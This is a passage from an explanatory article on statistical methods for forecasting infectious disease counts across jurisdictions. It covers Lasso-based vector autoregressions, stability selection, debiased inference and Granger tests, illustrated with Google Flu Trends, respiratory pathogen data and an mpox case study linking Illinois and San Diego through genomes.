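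They also applied both methods to Google Flu Trends, which estimated doctor visits for influenza-like illness from internet searches. The data covered 46 states for 260 weeks from 2006 to 2010. A VAR with two lags has 4,232 coefficients, apart from the constants. The Lasso kept 3,123 of them, or 74%, and the two-stage method kept 763, or 18%. In forecasts for 24 weeks in the second half of 2011, the two-stage model had the lowest RMSE of the three models and the full VAR had the highest.

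Both sparse models connect the six New England states with one another, and both include an influence from Colorado, Montana and Utah on a group of southern states that includes Texas and Louisiana. This agreement makes it less likely that the links are artifacts of the penalty. But both models used the same data, and Google calculated every state's series from the same 45 search terms. A national news story about influenza could change searches in all 46 states without any change in infections.

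### Stability selection

Repeating the selection on parts of the data can help find fragile links. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) fit the Lasso to many random halves of a dataset and keep only the predictors selected in a large share of the fits, such as 90%.

This limits the number of false selections. Let $m$ be the number of candidate predictors, $q$ the average number that the Lasso selects from each half, and τ the required share. If the Lasso selects no useless predictor more often than the average candidate, the expected number of useless predictors that pass is at most

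$$\frac{q^2}{(2\tau-1)\,m}$$

With 200 candidates, ten selections per half and a required share of 90%, the limit is about 0.6.

The guarantee does not carry over to time series, according to *On Selecting Stable Predictors in Time Series Models* (2019), because random subsampling ignores the dependence between neighbouring weeks. The paper proposes sampling blocks of consecutive weeks instead. This is discouraging for a short disease series, because if a county has had only one large outbreak, a link that comes from that outbreak will disappear from the blocks that don't contain it.

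Stability selection also has trouble with near-identical predictors. In the example of C and D, the Lasso might select each county in about half the subsamples, so neither would reach 90%, even though nearly every model would include one or the other. Statisticians call this vote splitting. Faletto and Bien simulated ten noisy copies of one strong predictor, and many weaker predictors had higher selection rates than the copies.

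Their remedy is to group similar predictors, count how often the Lasso selects any member of a group, and use a weighted average of the group as one predictor. For disease counts, a group could be several neighbouring counties, or adjacent lags of one jurisdiction, such as Illinois's counts from 22 to 25 weeks earlier.

Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, look for several interchangeable models instead of one. In one of their simulations, with a required share of 80%, ordinary stability selection kept no predictors and had a squared forecast error of 17.38. Grouping kept eight predictors and had an error of 9.20, while their method kept twelve and had an error of 0.32. Applied to case counts, their method could give the health department both the model with C and the model with D, which would describe the evidence better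 than naming one county.

### Testing a coefficient after selection

A forecaster may instead want a confidence interval for a particular link. The usual formula doesn't work for Lasso coefficients, because the penalty pulls them toward zero. A debiased Lasso estimates this shrinkage from the relation between the predictors and the residuals, then adds it back.

In the earlier example of the city and its suburb, the Lasso with λ = 0.2 gave the city a coefficient of 0.60 and the suburb zero. The residuals have a covariance of 0.20 with the city's count and 0.14 with the suburb's. Adjusting for the correlation between the two places gives corrections of 0.18 and 0.03, so the debiased coefficients are 0.78 and 0.03, the same as least squares would give. With 100 independent weeks, the 95% intervals run from about 0.63 to 0.93 for the city and from −0.12 to 0.18 for the suburb. The city is a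 Granger predictor, but the suburb's interval includes zero, so we can't tell whether it is one too.

Debiasing is still possible when there are too many predictors, relative to rows, for least squares. The forecaster approximates the adjustment for correlation by running a separate Lasso regression of each predictor on all the others. *Inference for High-Dimensional Local Projection* (2026) applies this method to local projections, the economists' version of direct forecasts for each horizon.

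Debiasing requires a stronger sparsity assumption. The review *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) requires the number of useful predictors in an equation to be well below $\sqrt{T}/\log m$. This bound is about 2.9 with 100 rows and 32 candidates. It is between 1.0 and 1.6 for San Diego's mpox equation, which has 200 candidates and between 26 and about 70 rows. The condition describes large samples and isn't an exact cutoff, but even one useful own lag and one useful cross lag may be too many.

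Hecq, Margaritella and Smeekes (2019), in *Granger Causality Testing in High-Dimensional VARs*, designed a test for all of one series' lags together. To test whether A is a Granger predictor of B, the forecaster would:

1. Use the Lasso to select predictors of B's count from all the series except A.
2. Use the Lasso to select predictors of each of A's lags from the same candidates.
3. Test whether A's lags improve a least squares equation for B that includes every predictor selected in either step.

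The second step protects against omitting a jurisdiction that affects both A and B. Suppose a large city strongly affects A and modestly affects B. The first Lasso may drop the city, and the model would then attribute the city's effect on B to A's lags. Hecq and colleagues found that the test performed well in simulations, even when the true model wasn't sparse.

A link too weak to detect in one dataset may be detectable across several. *Joint modeling and inference of multiple-subject high-dimensional sparse vector autoregressive models* (2025) fits related VARs to several subjects, divides each debiased coefficient by its standard error, and adds up the squares of these ratios. If the coefficient is zero for every subject, the sum follows a chi-square distribution. The subjects could be influenza seasons, if they are roughly independent. Ratios of 1.6 in four seasons would each fall short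 of the usual 1.96, but their squares add up to 10.2, above the 5% cutoff of 9.5 for the sum. However, squaring discards the sign, so a link positive in two seasons and negative in the other two would also pass.

Craddock and colleagues describe their long lags as significant but report no test of any coefficient. They mention the debiased Lasso only as a possible way to improve their prediction intervals.

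### Significant lags without better forecasts

Passing a test on past data doesn't guarantee a better forecast. In *Pathogen-Specific Temporal Coupling*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) checked both the fit to past data and the forecasts. For 95 weeks, they followed the percentage of tests that were positive for each of 11 pathogens, separately for outpatients and hospital patients. They tested whether changes among outpatients in the previous four weeks helped explain the change among hospital patients, after allowing for the hospital series' own past and the season.

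The standard test was significant for ten pathogens, but a bootstrap, which is more reliable for short series, supported only six. For each of those six, the table lists the extra share of variance that the outpatient data explained and how these data changed the error of one-week-ahead forecasts.

| Pathogen | Extra variance explained | Change in forecast RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Common human coronaviruses | 45% | 0% |
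| Influenza | 35% | −24% |
| Rhinovirus | 23% | −13% |
| Respiratory syncytial virus | 19% | −16% |
| Human metapneumovirus | 15% | +3% |
| Parainfluenza | 12% | +3% |

Forecasts did not improve for the pathogen with the strongest link in the past data. None of the improvements for other pathogens was significant one, two or four weeks ahead after correction for testing 11 pathogens. But there were only 38 one-week forecasts for each pathogen, so the 24% reduction for influenza may well be real. Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that outpatient data have not been shown to improve forecasts, which is a weaker claim than saying the data are useless.

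These lags could also arise because both series sample the same epidemic and people who become seriously ill may reach hospital later than others reach a clinic. Outpatients wouldn't have to infect hospital patients. Many links between jurisdictions can be explained in a similar way.

### Cross lags without transmission

A can be a Granger predictor of B even if neither infects the other, as in the earlier example of a large city that infects A after one week and B after two. If the model omits the city, the city's count varies independently from week to week, and A and B each add local noise with the same variance as the city's count, then A's count last week has a coefficient of 0.5 in B's equation and explains 25% of the variance in B's count. It then makes sense to use A's counts to forecast B, but stopping every infection in A would not prevent any cases in B.

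Shared seasons can do the same. If cold weather arrives or school starts in A a week earlier than in B, A's counts will rise first. Holidays can instead give a negative cross lag. When clinics in both counties close and catch up a week later, a low count in A comes before a high count in B.

Reporting delays can reverse the apparent direction of spread. Suppose infection travels from B to A in one week, B takes four weeks to report a case and A takes one. An infection in B in week 0 appears in the counts in week 4, and the infection it causes in A appears in week 2. A's counts then lead B's by two weeks, although B is the source.

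Weekly data also hide fast transmission. If the virus travels from A to B and both places report the cases in the same week, the link appears only as a correlation between the model's errors for A and B. Heaps and colleagues draw VARs as graphs, with an arrow for a cross lag and an undirected line for this kind of same-week link.

Data from a distant place can help to detect a cause that both places share. Liu and colleagues suggest that data from southern China helped to forecast Beijing's respiratory infections because they reflect national seasonal activity. Data from neighbouring provinces helped slightly less, so the result is weak evidence that infection spread to Beijing from those provinces.

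Reading each selected coefficient as a causal effect can also be misleading. In Liu and colleagues' model, a higher share of positive influenza A tests in Beijing lowered the forecast of the city's respiratory infections for the following week. They warn against concluding that influenza prevents infections, since correlated predictors in the same equation can receive opposite signs.

A forecaster can rule out some of these explanations by adding the season and the national average to the model, and by testing the link in the reverse direction. For SARS-CoV-2, Chen, Tong and colleagues found significant lags in both directions, which a shared cause could produce. These checks can't rule out a source that is missing from the data.

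### Illinois and San Diego

Unlike most forecasters, Craddock and colleagues also looked for evidence in virus genomes. The mpox virus accumulates mutations as it spreads, so viruses with the same mutations belong to the same branch of a family tree. A statistical model can use the dates and places of the samples to estimate when each branch began and where its ancestors were. Their tree contained 2,571 genomes from 2023 and 2024, including 29 from San Diego County, which reported 136 cases over the period.

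The 29 genomes came from five separate introductions. The probabilities in the table are for the most likely immediate source.

| Cluster | San Diego genomes | Latest common ancestor | Immediate source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | September 2023 | California, 0.96 |
| B | 19 | September 2023 | Illinois, 0.72 |
| C | 4 | June 2024 | Los Angeles County, 0.69 |
| D | 1 | – | California, 1.00 |
| E | 1 | – | Canada, 0.72 |

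The virus in cluster B may also have arrived from elsewhere in California, with a probability of 0.27. Wherever it arrived from, it descended from virus that circulated in Illinois in April 2023, with a probability of 1.0. Craddock and colleagues calculate a lag of about 22–28 weeks, which matches the lags of 23 and 24 weeks in the VAR-Lasso. They present this match as external validation of the model.

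The genomes are strong evidence for the third claim in one case, because they link most of San Diego's sequenced infections to an earlier outbreak in Illinois without using the case counts. They are weaker evidence that the model can find such routes. Every fit of the model included the weeks in October and November 2023 when Cluster B's samples were collected, and San Diego's counts peaked that October. With 25 lags available, any other jurisdiction's peak in the preceding 25 weeks lines up with San Diego's at some lag.

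The match in timing adds little to the match in place, because Illinois peaked in April and San Diego in October, and any method that connects these two outbreaks will give a lag of about six months. The more informative result is that the model favoured Illinois over the six other jurisdictions. A random choice among the seven would have been right one time in seven. The 19 genomes all descend from one introduction, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

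The pattern of peaks repeated once, when Illinois peaked again in February 2024 and San Diego followed in July. The VAR-Lasso forecast for July was closer than those of the other two models. But the genomes do not support the same route for the second peak. Cluster C is the only one that dates to the middle of 2024, and Illinois is not among its listed sources. Four genomes can't represent all the cases that summer, and Craddock and colleagues don't give C's ultimate source, so an older link to Illinois remains possible. Alternatively, the model may have forecast the rise well even though the virus came from somewhere else.

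The published coefficients cannot settle this because they are average magnitudes over all 42 fits, so they do not show whether the Illinois lags were already large before July 2024 or how often the Lasso dropped them. The 42 fits are also not independent confirmations, because every fit uses all the 2023 data. Publishing the coefficients from each fit, with their signs, would be an easy improvement.

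The length of the lag is another reason for caution. One patient's rash appears about a week after the previous patient's, so 23 weeks allow time for more than 20 successive infections. The lag is therefore too long to be the time that one infection takes to cause another, or that a traveller takes to reach San Diego. The chain of infections must have continued somewhere from April to September. If it had continued among reported cases in the eight jurisdictions, more recent counts should have been better predictors than counts from 23 weeks earlier. A 23-week lag suggests that the chain passed through unreported cases or places outside the model, unless the Lasso selected it by coincidence.

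Places outside the model matter for San Diego. Clusters A and D most likely came from California, which the analysis lists separately from Los Angeles County. The VAR-Lasso includes no other Californian jurisdiction, so it could not have selected that source.

Selected lags can suggest which links between jurisdictions to investigate. In 2023, the VAR-Lasso selected Illinois as a predictor for San Diego, and genomes independently connect Illinois to San Diego's largest sequenced cluster. This agreement is not enough to justify treating a rise in Illinois as a six-month warning for San Diego. It also doesn't show that the links selected for the other seven jurisdictions are real, because patient-level genomes were available only for San Diego.

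A placebo test would show how easily a link like this can arise by chance. The forecaster would shift each of the other jurisdictions' series by a random number of weeks, refit the model, and repeat this many times. If coefficients as large as Illinois's often appeared in the shifted data, the original ones would be weak evidence of a link. The next clear rise in Illinois could be a stronger test if the forecaster recorded the expected rise in San Diego before it began and the county sequenced samples from the cases that followed.
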